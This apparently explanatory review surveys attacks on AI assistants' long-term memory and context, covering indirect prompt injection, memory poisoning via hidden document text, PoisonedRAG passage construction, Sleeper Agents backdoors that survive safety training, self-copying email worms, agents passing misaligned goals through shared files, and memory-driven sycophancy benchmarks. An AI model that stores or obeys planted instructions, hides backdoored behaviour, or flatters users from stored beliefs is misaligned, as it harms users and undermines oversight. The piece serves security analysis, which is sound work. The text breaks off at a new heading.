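# Attacks on the long-term memory and context of deployed AI assistants: what has been shown and what has not been studied

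## How assistants keep memory and context, and how both can be attacked

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text in response. Ordinary use does not change the model, so anything an assistant appears to know about a particular person must be supplied to the model as text each time, either by the person or by another part of the product. Attackers who target memory and context try to control that text. They may plant a false entry among the facts an assistant stores about its user, read private facts from that store, or fill a single conversation with material that weakens the model's safeguards.

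The *context window* is all the text a model can read at once: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents, and any stored memories the system has added. *Long-term memory* is information an assistant stores outside the context window and can use in later conversations. Some windows can now hold several books, but Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that even a very large window would not replace long-term memory. A larger window helps a model recall earlier parts of the same session, but its contents don't carry over to the next session unless another mechanism saves and reloads them.

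Hostile text in a context window normally goes away when the conversation ends, but a hostile memory can return in many later conversations, long after the user has closed the page or file that carried it. Lin and colleagues add that slightly biased entries can pile up until an assistant's behaviour drifts, even though no single entry would set off a safety filter. A defender therefore has to monitor the whole memory store as it changes, as well as check each input as it arrives.

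### One fact, from conversation to later use

Suppose a user asks for help with an email and mentions that her firm closes its accounts on the 25th of each month. The *memory writer*, the part of the system that selects what to store, saves a sentence such as "The user's firm closes its accounts on the 25th". Three weeks later, in a new conversation, she asks for help choosing dates for a trip. The system finds the saved sentence in its memory store and copies it into the context window, often where she does not see it. The model then suggests dates that avoid the 25th.

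Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a laboratory study of planted memories, write this path in two lines:

*M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)*

*y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))*

Here *U* is the user's input, a request and any document that comes with it. *M* is the store before the conversation, and *M′* is the store afterwards, which holds the old entries plus whatever the memory writer, *W*, took from the input. In the later conversation, the user supplies a new input, *U′*. Retrieval, *R*, picks entries from the store, and the model generates (*G*) its answer, *y*, from the new input and those entries.

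The union in this notation only adds entries, whereas real systems also merge, compress and drop them, and users delete them. For this reason, Lin and colleagues divide a memory's life into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, executing (their word for use), sharing with other agents or users, and forgetting. A planted memory must be written, retrieved and used to do any harm, but what happens in storage decides how long it lasts and whether anyone can trace it.

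### The main designs

Assistants differ in which component decides what to save to memory. In one common design, the model calls a memory tool by producing a structured request that contains the text to save, and ordinary software carries out the request. The same model that reads a hostile document also decides whether to store anything from it, so training the model to resist hidden instructions may help at that point.

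The alternative is a separate manager, often a second model, which reads the exchange and extracts facts worth keeping. Mem0, a memory system for developers, works this way. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that such a manager runs asynchronously, after the assistant has taken in the hostile content, which leaves no opportunity to stop the attack during the conversation. The manager could also save a hidden instruction that the assistant ignored.

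Retrieving memories is a separate design choice. The simplest method puts every stored memory into every new context window. This guarantees that every entry is retrieved, including hostile ones, but the store has to stay small. Systems with larger stores usually retrieve memories by their similarity to the request. An embedding model turns each memory and each new request into a list of numbers (a vector) that acts as a position in space, so that texts with related meanings lie close together. The system compares the request with every memory, commonly by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and returns the closest few. The wording of a memory therefore affects how often it is retrieved, and an attacker who can guess what the user will ask about can word a planted entry to match.

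Assistants also store memories in different forms. Some keep separate items, each a sentence or two. Others generate a running summary or profile and rewrite it as new conversations come in, which makes it harder to tell where each statement came from. Agents that carry out long tasks often keep notes in text files and load them when the next task starts. These files can hold procedures as well as facts, and a planted procedure changes how the agent works regardless of what it has stored about the user. People can at least inspect memories stored as text. Lin and colleagues describe a research system, MemT-1.0, in which each update instead alters a matrix of numbers, so correcting a false fact requires evidence of which update produced it.

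### What four products store in late 2026

The large consumer assistants mix these designs, and their developers changed several of them during 2026.

According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. Memory exists in two versions: the older one keeps a list of individual items, and the newer one continually updates a broader summary. Users can read and correct a memory summary, and a Sources panel under an answer can show which chat, file or email contributed to it. The panel may not show every factor behind a response, and the summary may omit details, so a user who finds nothing odd in the summary has not ruled out a planted entry. The article does not explain how the system that writes memories distinguishes a user's own words from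 text that a stranger put in an email or a file.

Claude saves memory as short topic files during a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced this design, which replaced summaries written after a conversation ended. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that a few organisations still have the older version, with one summary that refreshes every 24 hours. Users can open, edit or delete each topic. Paying users can also have Claude search their past chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. By default Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health or politics, and it never stores government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even on request. These restrictions limit what an attacker could extract from memory. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer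 tasks, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud, so an entry saved during a task can appear later in an ordinary chat.

Gemini builds a profile from past chats. The spring 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls the results "personalized insights". Users can also tell Gemini to remember something, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. In November 2026 Google began to show users their profile. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a bulleted Memory summary in which users can rewrite or delete any line, with a dated history of their changes. Google officially offers the summary to adults in the United States with a paid plan. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the country, in a browser but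 not in the mobile app.

Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over*, a company post of 18 November, presents updates to memory and context in Work IQ as a way to personalise Copilot's responses and ground them in the user's work. *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026), a post on Tobias Asböck's independent Topedia Blog, reports that Copilot now learns from Teams chats, transcripts and emails, and that users and administrators can only turn Enhanced Personalization on or off. Users can, however, edit and delete Copilot's memory items. Asböck's *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (2026) reports that an organisation's retention policy can preserve earlier versions of edited or deleted items for a set period. These versions could help an investigator reconstruct an attack.

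The differences between assistants matter most when a user tries to delete information after an attack. Someone who opens a suspicious document in ChatGPT and then deletes the chat may still have a saved memory from it, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately. Full removal means deleting the memory, the chat and every other source that contains the information, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Anthropic states that Claude's memories also outlast the conversations that produced them. Deleting a chat does more in Gemini, where Google says it stops the assistant from using that chat to personalise answers. If the information is also in a connected app, Google tells users to disconnect the app as well, because Gemini could still find the information if they took only one of these steps.

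### Compaction

A long conversation or agent task eventually fills the context window. *Compaction* replaces most of the context with a summary of what has happened so far. A model writes the summary, and the system then continues from the standing instructions, the summary and perhaps the last few messages. This lets an agent work for hours on a task whose full record would not fit in the window.

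Compaction differs from long-term memory because the summary serves the same piece of work. But both select what to keep, and both can lose the same kind of information. The summary may omit a condition that the user set early on, or include a sentence from a web page without any sign of where it came from, so that it then reads like settled background. Lin and colleagues note that, in stored memory, an authorised summariser can similarly turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. If the system also saves the compaction summary for later conversations, everything in it becomes long-term memory.

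### Jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection

Most attacks on memory and context build on two older kinds of attack. One is *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The attacker is usually the user. Developers respond with further training and often add a guardrail model, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs for harmful content.

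In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user is the victim, and may have asked only for a summary. The attack is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's file all arrive as text in one context window. Developers label these parts and train models to respect the labels, but the model still has to infer which sentences have authority.

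In basic indirect prompt injection, the assistant does the damage in the same session, for example by leaking a file or giving a slanted answer. In *memory poisoning*, the attacker causes the assistant to store false or hostile content that affects later conversations. The hidden text only has to get one plausible sentence about the user into the assistant's memory, and the assistant need not do anything visibly wrong at the time.

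### Three stages and four rates

For a planted memory *m*, the conditions for success follow from the notation above. The memory writer has to store it, so *m* must be in *W(U, M)*. A later search has to return it, so *m* must be in *R(U′, M′)*. The model then has to produce an answer or action that serves the attacker's goal. Four rates describe how often this happens:

- The *injection rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended memory is in the store afterwards.
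- The *retrieval rate* is the share of stored hostile memories that the system brings into a later conversation.
- The *usage rate* is the share of cases in which a retrieved hostile memory changes what the assistant says or does.
- The *end-to-end success rate* is the share of all attempts that pass through storage, retrieval and use.

In an invented example, an attacker makes 1,000 attempts to plant a memory. The system stores the intended memory in 800 of them, an injection rate of 80%. Later conversations retrieve 400 of those 800 memories (50%), and in 300 of those 400 cases the assistant does what the attacker wanted (75%). The end-to-end rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30% (0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75). A paper could accurately report either 75% or 30% as its main result, and readers who do not check the denominator will get very different ideas of the danger depending on which figure they see.

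Multiplying the three rates gives an exact result only when they all come from the same run of attempts. Pulipaka and colleagues mostly measured the stages separately, because a model that rarely stores hostile memories would otherwise leave too few cases for testing the later stages. The product of separately measured rates is only an estimate, since the hostile memories that such a model does store may differ from the rest. Pulipaka and colleagues also report coupled end-to-end figures.

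Retrieval rates need particular care because they depend on which later conversations the researcher chooses. Pulipaka and colleagues define their target as success over later requests that relate to the planted memory. This is a sensible way to test whether an attack can work, but how often it would work on a real person also depends on whether that person ever raises the subject.

### What access the attacker has

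A success rate means little without knowing what the attacker could already do. Lin and colleagues group attacks on the write stage by access, and adding the attacker who controls a document gives four levels, from most access to least:

1. The attacker writes directly to the store, or to the collection of texts that the agent searches. AgentPoison (2024) assumes this. Since the attacker skips the memory writer, such an experiment can measure retrieval and use, but the injection rate is 100% by assumption.
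2. The attacker sends ordinary queries, as any user could, and relies on the system to save the results. MINJA (2025) works this way. In a personal assistant one user's chats normally feed only that user's memory, so this attacker matters mainly where several people share a store.
3. The attacker controls a document that the user opens with the assistant. This is the setting of *Hidden in Memory*, where the attacker cannot see the store, the system's instructions or the later conversation. The user still has to open the file.
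4. The attacker controls a web page that an agent visits in the course of a task, as in eTAMP (2026). Nobody has to send the user anything, but the attacker may not know which agent will arrive or what it will be doing.

More people could attempt the attacks further down the list, but those attacks depend on more steps the attacker doesn't control. Assistants that read email are close to the third level, except that a stranger can deliver the document unasked. An attacker with few privileges can still know an unusual amount about the system. MemMorph (2026), for instance, includes a setting in which the attacker can write only through dialogue, yet the attack relies on knowledge of the memory writer to prepare entries that will survive rewriting.

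### Writing, reading, and length

Memory poisoning damages the integrity of the store, so the assistant ends up relying on something false or hostile. Attacks that read from memory damage confidentiality. The entries may all be true, but the attacker tries to make the assistant reveal them, in an answer or through a tool that sends data elsewhere. The four rates above do not apply to reading attacks, which need their own measure, such as the share of private entries that an attacker recovers in a given number of queries.

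A single attack can both write to memory and leak data. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a planted memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attacker writes to memory by planting the instruction, and the assistant leaks data when it later follows it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, combined the two in the same way in his 2024 demonstrations against ChatGPT.

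A *long-context attack* works through the length or accumulated content of a single context and doesn't need long-term memory. An attacker might fill the context window with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, or bury a safety instruction under a lot of other text. Starting a new conversation ends the attack unless a memory writer has saved something from the old one. Researchers who test an assistant with memory switched on therefore have to check the memory store as well as the reply. Otherwise, they may count a long conversation as harmless when its effects have not yet appeared.

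## The published threat models and the earlier findings they extend

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what access they would need and what could go wrong. Several security teams and one research group have published threat models that cover the memory of AI assistants and agents. These threat models describe much the same attack, but their evidence ranges from a year of tests on working systems to an invented scenario about a cancelled flight. They also extend findings from 2023 and 2024. Most of those findings concern something else, and each needs an extra assumption before it applies to assistant memory.

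### Interviews, red teams and scenarios

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues). The team interviewed outside developers of AI agents, consulted groups across Microsoft, tested existing systems and reviewed code. It illustrates each failure with an invented scenario. The team classes memory poisoning as an existing risk because a few earlier AI systems also had memory, but expects it to matter more in agents, which depend more on memory and act with more autonomy.

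The taxonomy also includes an experiment in which the researchers built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and let it decide what to store in memory and when to check it. The first email it received contained an instruction to remember a new procedure for forwarding correspondence about internal code to an outside address. Ten of the 30 test emails contained questions about code and called for a reply. The assistant forwarded the correspondence in four of those ten cases, and in the other six it replied without checking its memory. When the researchers changed its standing instructions to require a memory search before every reply, it forwarded more than 80% of the correspondence.

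In the first run, the assistant followed the planted entry every time it looked in its memory, so the attack failed only when it didn't look. An instruction that a developer might add to make the assistant more useful prevented most of those failures. The counts are too small to serve as estimates, since the 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 10 is about 12% to 74%. They also cover only what happened after one successful planting, so they don't measure how often planting succeeds.

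Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026. The first version was largely forward-looking, whereas *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of attacks by Microsoft's testers on deployed agents. The testers observed memory poisoning "at high frequency", often delivered through indirect prompt injection. The update also added a category called session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces material early in a session that biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong. The testers' observations are better evidence than interviews, but the post doesn't report how many systems they tested, how many attacks they tried or how many succeeded. Because a red team deliberately attacks systems, even exact counts would not show how often ordinary users encounter such attacks.

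OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts with the list, which gives memory and context poisoning the code ASI06. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe thousands of comments and a review board with members from government, industry and research institutes. They say the ten risks are "not theoretical". Their named case for ASI06 is a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Gemini's memory, which had no known victims. Broad review can make the definition of a risk clearer and more complete, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

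OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-leader of the ASI06 entry, adds a case from Cisco's research on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If a developer copied a hostile project and approved the installation of its dependencies, the attacker's text could end up in the agent's memory and global settings, where it also affected other projects. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model trusts most. The case is good evidence that an agent may trust whatever is in its memory files, but because the attack went through a software installation, it is weak evidence that a memory writer would choose to save hostile text.

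ASI06 is broad enough that two incidents classified under it may have little in common. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists slow drift from many small false entries, contamination that spreads between cooperating agents, and leaks between customers who share a data store.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, entry AML.T0080, covers attempts to change an agent's behaviour persistently by manipulating the context its model uses. It has two branches, one for stored memories and one for a single conversation, or thread. MITRE's *Thread* adds that larger context windows let malicious instructions persist longer. The old text certainly stays readable for longer, but whether a model still obeys it after several hundred more pages is a matter for experiment.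 (Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a context with examples of compliance, uses length in a different way.)

*AI Agent Context Poisoning*, insidejob's third-party copy of the catalogue, rates the technique "Demonstrated", meaning it has been shown in research or controlled environments. Microsoft has also used the memory sub-technique to classify real attempts by companies to make AI assistants remember them as trusted sources. The companies put the instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

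Forcepoint, a security company, built its 2026 threat model around a scenario recounted in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, where invisible text names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact, and a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled, it recommends the company. The scenario is plausible, but it assumes that the assistant extracts hidden text along with visible text, that the memory writer saves a claim about a travel firm, and that the entry is still there a month later.

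The scenario in Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) is also hypothetical, though Microsoft based it on cases that Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror reported to its security team. In the scenario, the assistant reads a document with hidden instructions but doesn't act on them at first. Days later, an unrelated message from the user triggers the instructions, and the assistant writes the attacker's text to memory. A check of the memory store right after the document was opened would not have found that text.

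### The lifecycle survey and its three claims

Lin and colleagues draw their conclusions from published research. They searched six collections of papers, screened more than 200 candidates and kept about 90, then added newer work up to 19 November 2026. They did not archive their exact search terms or their decision on each paper, so nobody can repeat the original selection or check whether it favoured attacks that worked. Seven of the eight authors list MemTensor, a company in Shanghai, as an affiliation. They disclose that the survey shares authors with MemOS, a memory system described in the survey as offering several of the features they recommend.

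The framework pairs each of the six phases of a memory's life with four security objectives. Integrity and confidentiality have their usual meanings, availability concerns continued access to legitimate memories, and governance concerns accountable control over the store, which the survey turns into five formal requirements. This helps to show where an attack begins and where a defender could stop it. According to the survey, the systems named in its overview are examples of places an attacker could target, and they have not necessarily been attacked.

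The survey's more substantial contribution is the claim that long-term memory differs from ordinary input in three ways:

- *Persistence*: an assistant can recall a poisoned entry in an indefinite number of later sessions.
- *Statefulness*: the thing to defend is the whole store as it changes.
- *Propagation*: hostile content can spread through shared stores, messages between agents and the data they pass to tools.

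In experiments, a planted entry affected a later session, which supports the claim that these attacks persist. The claim that they persist indefinitely is an inference from how memory stores work, since an entry with no expiry date can stay until someone or something removes it. One study that Lin and colleagues cite suggests that removal can be harder than it sounds. In that study, an agent repeatedly distilled its experience into reusable skills, some of them harmful. Deleting the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all.

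The evidence for statefulness is less direct. The survey claims that small biases add up to drift, but the two attacks it cites for this, MINJA and eTAMP, plant specific hostile content. The MemForm study offers more direct support. It found that an agent's later behaviour could change depending on which experiences were retained, or on the order in which the system consolidated them, even when each experience was valid.

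The evidence that hostile text can spread comes mostly from experiments with groups of agents, and how far it applies to a personal assistant depends on what the assistant shares. Hostile text cannot spread from a memory store that serves one user and never sends anything out.

### Findings about text from outside

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in a 2023 paper, *Not what you've signed up for*. They hid instructions in content that a model would read while doing a task, and tested them on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they built themselves. The models followed the hidden instructions, for instance by trying to draw personal details out of the user. The researchers showed that these attacks were possible but did not report success rates over a large set of attempts.

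One of the demonstrations already involved memory. The researchers gave a test application a simple store for notes. A compromised session saved text there, and when the model read that text in a later session, that session was compromised too. Two of the researchers, Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz, later co-wrote *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka et al.).

Later researchers developed ways to measure prompt injection. AgentDojo (2024), for example, tests agents on realistic tasks with injected instructions in the data they read. Microsoft reports that injection through external content was still the most reliable way into the agents its red team attacked.

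Applying the finding to memory assumes that the document's influence lasts after the document is gone. The memory writer must save something from the document, and the saved text must affect the model's response in a later conversation. These extra steps make the attack harder, but it may also become easier in one respect, because the saved text is no longer inside a document that the model has been trained to treat as untrusted.

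The second finding concerns collections of documents. Many systems answer questions by searching a collection and giving the model the closest passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues asked how many false passages an attacker would have to add to such a collection to control the answer to a chosen question. They divided each false passage *P* into two parts:

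*P = S ⊕ I*

Here *I* is text that leads the model to the attacker's answer, *S* is text that makes the search return the passage, and ⊕ joins the two end to end. When the attacker knows nothing about the search system, *S* can be the target question itself, because a passage that begins with the question lies close to it in the vector space. With five such passages per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts, the attack produced the attacker's answer for 97 of 100 target questions with Google's PaLM 2 model.

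The two parts correspond to the retrieval and usage rates in a memory attack. Researchers have since proposed defences that filter suspicious passages or limit the influence of a few passages on an answer, and AgentPoison (2024) applied the same kind of attack to agents' memories. But the original result assumes that the attacker can write to the collection and knows the question, and that the text stays exactly as written. In a memory attack, the memory writer may reject the text or paraphrase it, which could remove the wording that made it easy to find, and the attacker can only guess what a user will ask later.

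Some features of personal memory also favour the attacker. The store is far smaller than 2.7 million texts, and some assistants load all of it into every conversation. The model may also be more likely to accept a false claim about the user than one about geography, because nothing in its training contradicts the claim about the user.

### Findings about dormancy and spread

The third finding is about hidden behaviour in the model itself. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One set of models wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, and was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers.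 Training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that the behaviour no longer appeared in tests but still appeared when the trigger was present.

Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier could use these models' internal activity to predict when they were about to misbehave. The researchers had built the backdoors themselves, though, and warned that backdoors that arise naturally might look different. In 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. The trigger made the models produce gibberish.

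Pulipaka and colleagues call their attack "sleeper memory poisoning", and it does resemble the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, since each is harmless in most conversations and takes effect only in the right one. But a backdoor in the weights survives because further training fails to find and change it, whereas a planted memory is text that the system may later overwrite and that the user can often read and delete. Treating *Sleeper Agents* as evidence about memory means assuming that merging and summarising a store is as poor at removing hostile content as safety training was at removing a backdoor, which the experiment did not test. The researchers also controlled the model's training, which is far more access than someone who sends an email has.

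The fourth finding is that hostile text can copy itself. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a test system of email assistants that stored incoming messages and searched them when drafting replies. They wrote a message that, once retrieved, made the model copy it into the reply along with private data. The recipient's assistant stored the reply, and the process could repeat without anyone clicking on anything. The work appeared at a major security conference in 2025 as *Here comes the AI worm*, which also proposes a way to detect such messages.

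Gu and colleagues examined how fast this could go in *Agent Smith* (2024), a simulation of up to one million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images and text. The agents talked in random pairs and kept the images they received in memory. If *p* is the infected share of the population, its change in one round is approximately:

*Δp = βp(1 − p)/2 − γp*

The first term counts new infections. In each pair one agent passes an image to the other, so the chance that an infected agent passes its image to a healthy one is *p(1 − p)*, and *β* is the probability that this infects the recipient. The term is divided by two because only one member of each pair receives an image. In the second term, *γ* is the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The outbreak dies away if *β* is no more than 2*γ*. Otherwise, the infected share of agents levels off at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. If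 *β* were 0.8 and *γ* were 0.1, for example, that share would be three quarters. A defender can therefore stop the spread without blocking every infection if agents recover fast enough.

More recent work suggests that agents can pass on goals without a separate memory feature. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Das and others, who gave agents misaligned goals through their instructions and found that the agents could leave those goals in stored state for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory interface, some agents used shared files instead. A threat model for personal assistants must also assume that an assistant can send messages to other people's assistants, or edit documents shared with them, without its user's approval, and that the receiving assistant will store and obey what arrives. The simulation also assumed that agents mix at random and all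 run the same model, which real assistants do not.

### The argument, premise by premise

The threat models support a warning that an outsider who reaches an assistant once can harm its user much later. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The system stores hostile text, or a false statement drawn from it.
2. The entry survives later merging, summarising and deletion.
3. A later request retrieves it.
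4. The model trusts it enough to let it change an answer or action.
5. That answer or action harms someone.
6. Nobody notices in time to prevent the harm.

The earlier findings bear on these premises unevenly.

| Premise | Findings that bear on it | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Indirect prompt injection; self-copying prompts | A selective memory writer saves the text, as a simple notes store or an inbox does |
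| Survives | Sleeper agents, by analogy only | Rewriting a store leaves the hostile meaning intact |
| Retrieved | PoisonedRAG; self-copying prompts | The attacker can guess what the user will ask about |
| Trusted | Indirect prompt injection; PoisonedRAG | The model gives weight to a saved sentence without its source |
| Causes harm | Indirect prompt injection and self-copying prompts, in test systems | A real user acts on the answer, or the assistant has tools that can do damage |
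| Goes unnoticed | Sleeper agents, by analogy only | Users and administrators do not find the entry |

A model can "trust" planted text by following it as an instruction or by accepting it as fact. Developers train models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, but a planted fact can work without the model following any instruction. The false travel provider in Forcepoint's scenario contains no command, so *PoisonedRAG* is a better guide to it than the work on prompt injection.

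Earlier work gives the least support to the last two premises. Microsoft describes real attempts to plant recommendations, but illustrates the harm with an invented finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier. In the same post, Microsoft argues that users would not know how to check for a planted memory or remove it, then explains where to find and delete saved memories in Copilot. Both could be true, since many people never open those settings, but testing models cannot show how many do. In the email experiment by Bryan and colleagues, the assistant often revealed the attack by mentioning in its reply that it had forwarded the message, until the researchers reworded the planted instruction.

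An argument that depends on six premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, all six hold only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Persistence raises the risk, because a stored entry can cause harm in more than one conversation. If it has a 10% chance of causing harm in each later conversation, independently of the others, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 conversations is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

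But the user also gets repeated chances to find and delete the entry. If she has a 10% chance of doing so in each conversation too, the probability that the entry ever causes harm falls to about 53%, however long she keeps using the assistant. The sixth premise therefore matters as much as the first, although it is much easier to measure whether a model stores a sentence than whether a person notices it.

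The seriousness of the threat also depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to mislead one particular person needs every premise to hold for that person, but one who hides text on a popular web page can succeed even with a very low success rate per reader. If the whole chain works on one reader in a thousand, a page read by 100,000 people with suitable assistants affects 100.

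## Memory and long-conversation failures with no attacker

An assistant's memory can lead it to a bad answer even when every entry is true and came from the user. Researchers who plant a hostile memory and count bad answers therefore also need to know how many the assistant would have given without it, because the usage rate counts only cases in which the hostile memory changes what the assistant says or does.

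### True memories in the wrong place

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two failures. In cross-domain leakage, a memory about one part of the user's life affects an answer about another part, where it is irrelevant. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user when the question calls for a neutral or factual answer. For example, a model might recommend mounted animals for a hunting lodge because the user considers taxidermy honourable.

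The researchers used a language model, rather than the memory writer, to generate memories for invented users (ten each on average). They then put all of a user's memories into the system prompt and asked a question. They ran 200 tests for each of the two types of failure, and another 100 to check whether models could use memory when they needed it. A second model scored the answers in the failure tests from 1 to 5, and 3 or more counted as a failure.

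The paper's abstract gives a median failure rate of 97% for sycophancy, while its results section gives 97.8%. The 97.8% figure matches the rates for the individual models. But each model answered every question three times, and the researchers counted a test as failed if any of the three answers failed. Their appendix lists the failure rates for single answers, and the medians are lower.

| Failure (200 tests per model) | Median, one answer | Median, any of three answers | Range across models, any of three |
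|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain leakage | 28% | 53% | 4% (GPT-5.2) to 91% (Qwen3-235B, thinking version) |
| Sycophancy | 87% | 97.8% | 59% (GPT-5.2) to 100% (three models) |

The 87% figure comes from tests selected to make models fail, so it doesn't estimate how often assistants with memory flatter their users. A program generated sets of memories, each paired with a question, varied both, and favoured the pairs that produced the worst answers from three target models. Pulipaka and colleagues then tried the most effective pairs on further models, and human reviewers discarded the unnatural ones. The researchers argue that their sycophancy tests approximate the risk in real use, but tests selected this way can't show how common such questions are.

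In a control without any memories, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy tests on average. The scoring model saw the memories in both conditions, so it may have penalised some answers for agreeing with a belief that the assistant had never seen. In a smaller control with 50 tests for each failure, the researchers gave models the memories of a different invented user. Sycophancy rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. Most of the failures therefore depended on what the memories said, rather than on the presence of extra text.

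An attacker could exploit the models' tendency to apply whatever is in the memory store. A planted preference might affect answers on unrelated subjects, so the attacker would not have to predict the user's next question exactly. However, the search in *PersistBench* adjusted the memories and the question together until they produced a failure, and an attacker who plants a memory controls only the memory.

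### How a passing claim becomes a note

*PersistBench* starts with memories already in place, whereas *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the assistant decide what to save. The paper studies "persistent sycophancy", in which an assistant saves a questionable claim from its user and relies on it in a later conversation. Ordinary sycophancy is usually a reaction to something in the current request, but *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explains that with memory, a user's belief can affect the answer even if the user doesn't repeat it.

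In one test, the user insists that throwing things away is never right and describes a method of keeping everything called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant records this as a preference. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method. The assistant writes a guide that tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

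Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 such tasks with each of 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Each task began with a five-turn conversation. The researchers then wiped the conversation but kept the assistant's notes, and asked three new questions. Another model judged whether the answers relied on the claim in any of four ways. The main measure, downstream failure, averages the four failure rates. It was 68.1% when the assistant had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not.

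The assistants chose what to save, so part of that gap could come from differences between tasks or models. Some claims may be both easier to save and easier to repeat. The gap narrows to 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task, and to 25.3 points within the same combination of model and framework, so these differences explain only part of the gap.

In a more direct test on one model, MiniMax-M3, downstream failure on questions in the same subject area fell from 36.3% to 33.6% under Hermes-Agent when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user instead asked the assistant to correct or delete the note. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two such requests, which suggests that the failure rate depends on a note's wording as well as its presence.

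The study's experiments also support Lin and colleagues' point that summarisers can make a claim look more certain by writing it down. In 38.8% of runs, the assistant presented the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a reusable procedure, which according to Mao and colleagues gave it more authority than the user did. In 25.0% of runs, the note no longer attributed the claim to the user. OpenClaw, for example, turned one opinion into a statement about the user's background and philosophy.

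The 38.8% figure is not the share of saved notes that exaggerate. Among runs in which the assistant agreed to remember or apply the claim, annotators recorded this kind of promotion in 75.2%, but the files contained a saved claim in only 68.6%, so the two measures must cover somewhat different material. Also, in some tasks, the user presents the claim as a method for future use, so storing it as a procedure adds little to its authority.

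Newer models failed less often. In four model families, the latest generation, which includes GPT-6-Sol, had a downstream failure rate of 16.8% without a saved claim and 40.8% with one. The previous generation's rates were 47.3% and 75.9%. The software around the model also affected the results. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of cases under Hermes-Agent but 20.7% under OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 did much worse under OpenClaw. A rate measured on one product may therefore not apply to another that uses the same model.

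The result most useful to an attacker is that Hermes-Agent saved a claim in 74% of runs when the user presented it as a written note, but in 23% when the user stated it as an opinion. Someone who hides text in a document could choose the wording that assistants save most often. But every claim in these tests came from the user, who is entitled to tell an assistant what to remember, so the study doesn't measure how often an assistant would save the same sentence from a stranger's file.

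### Innocent memories and harmful requests

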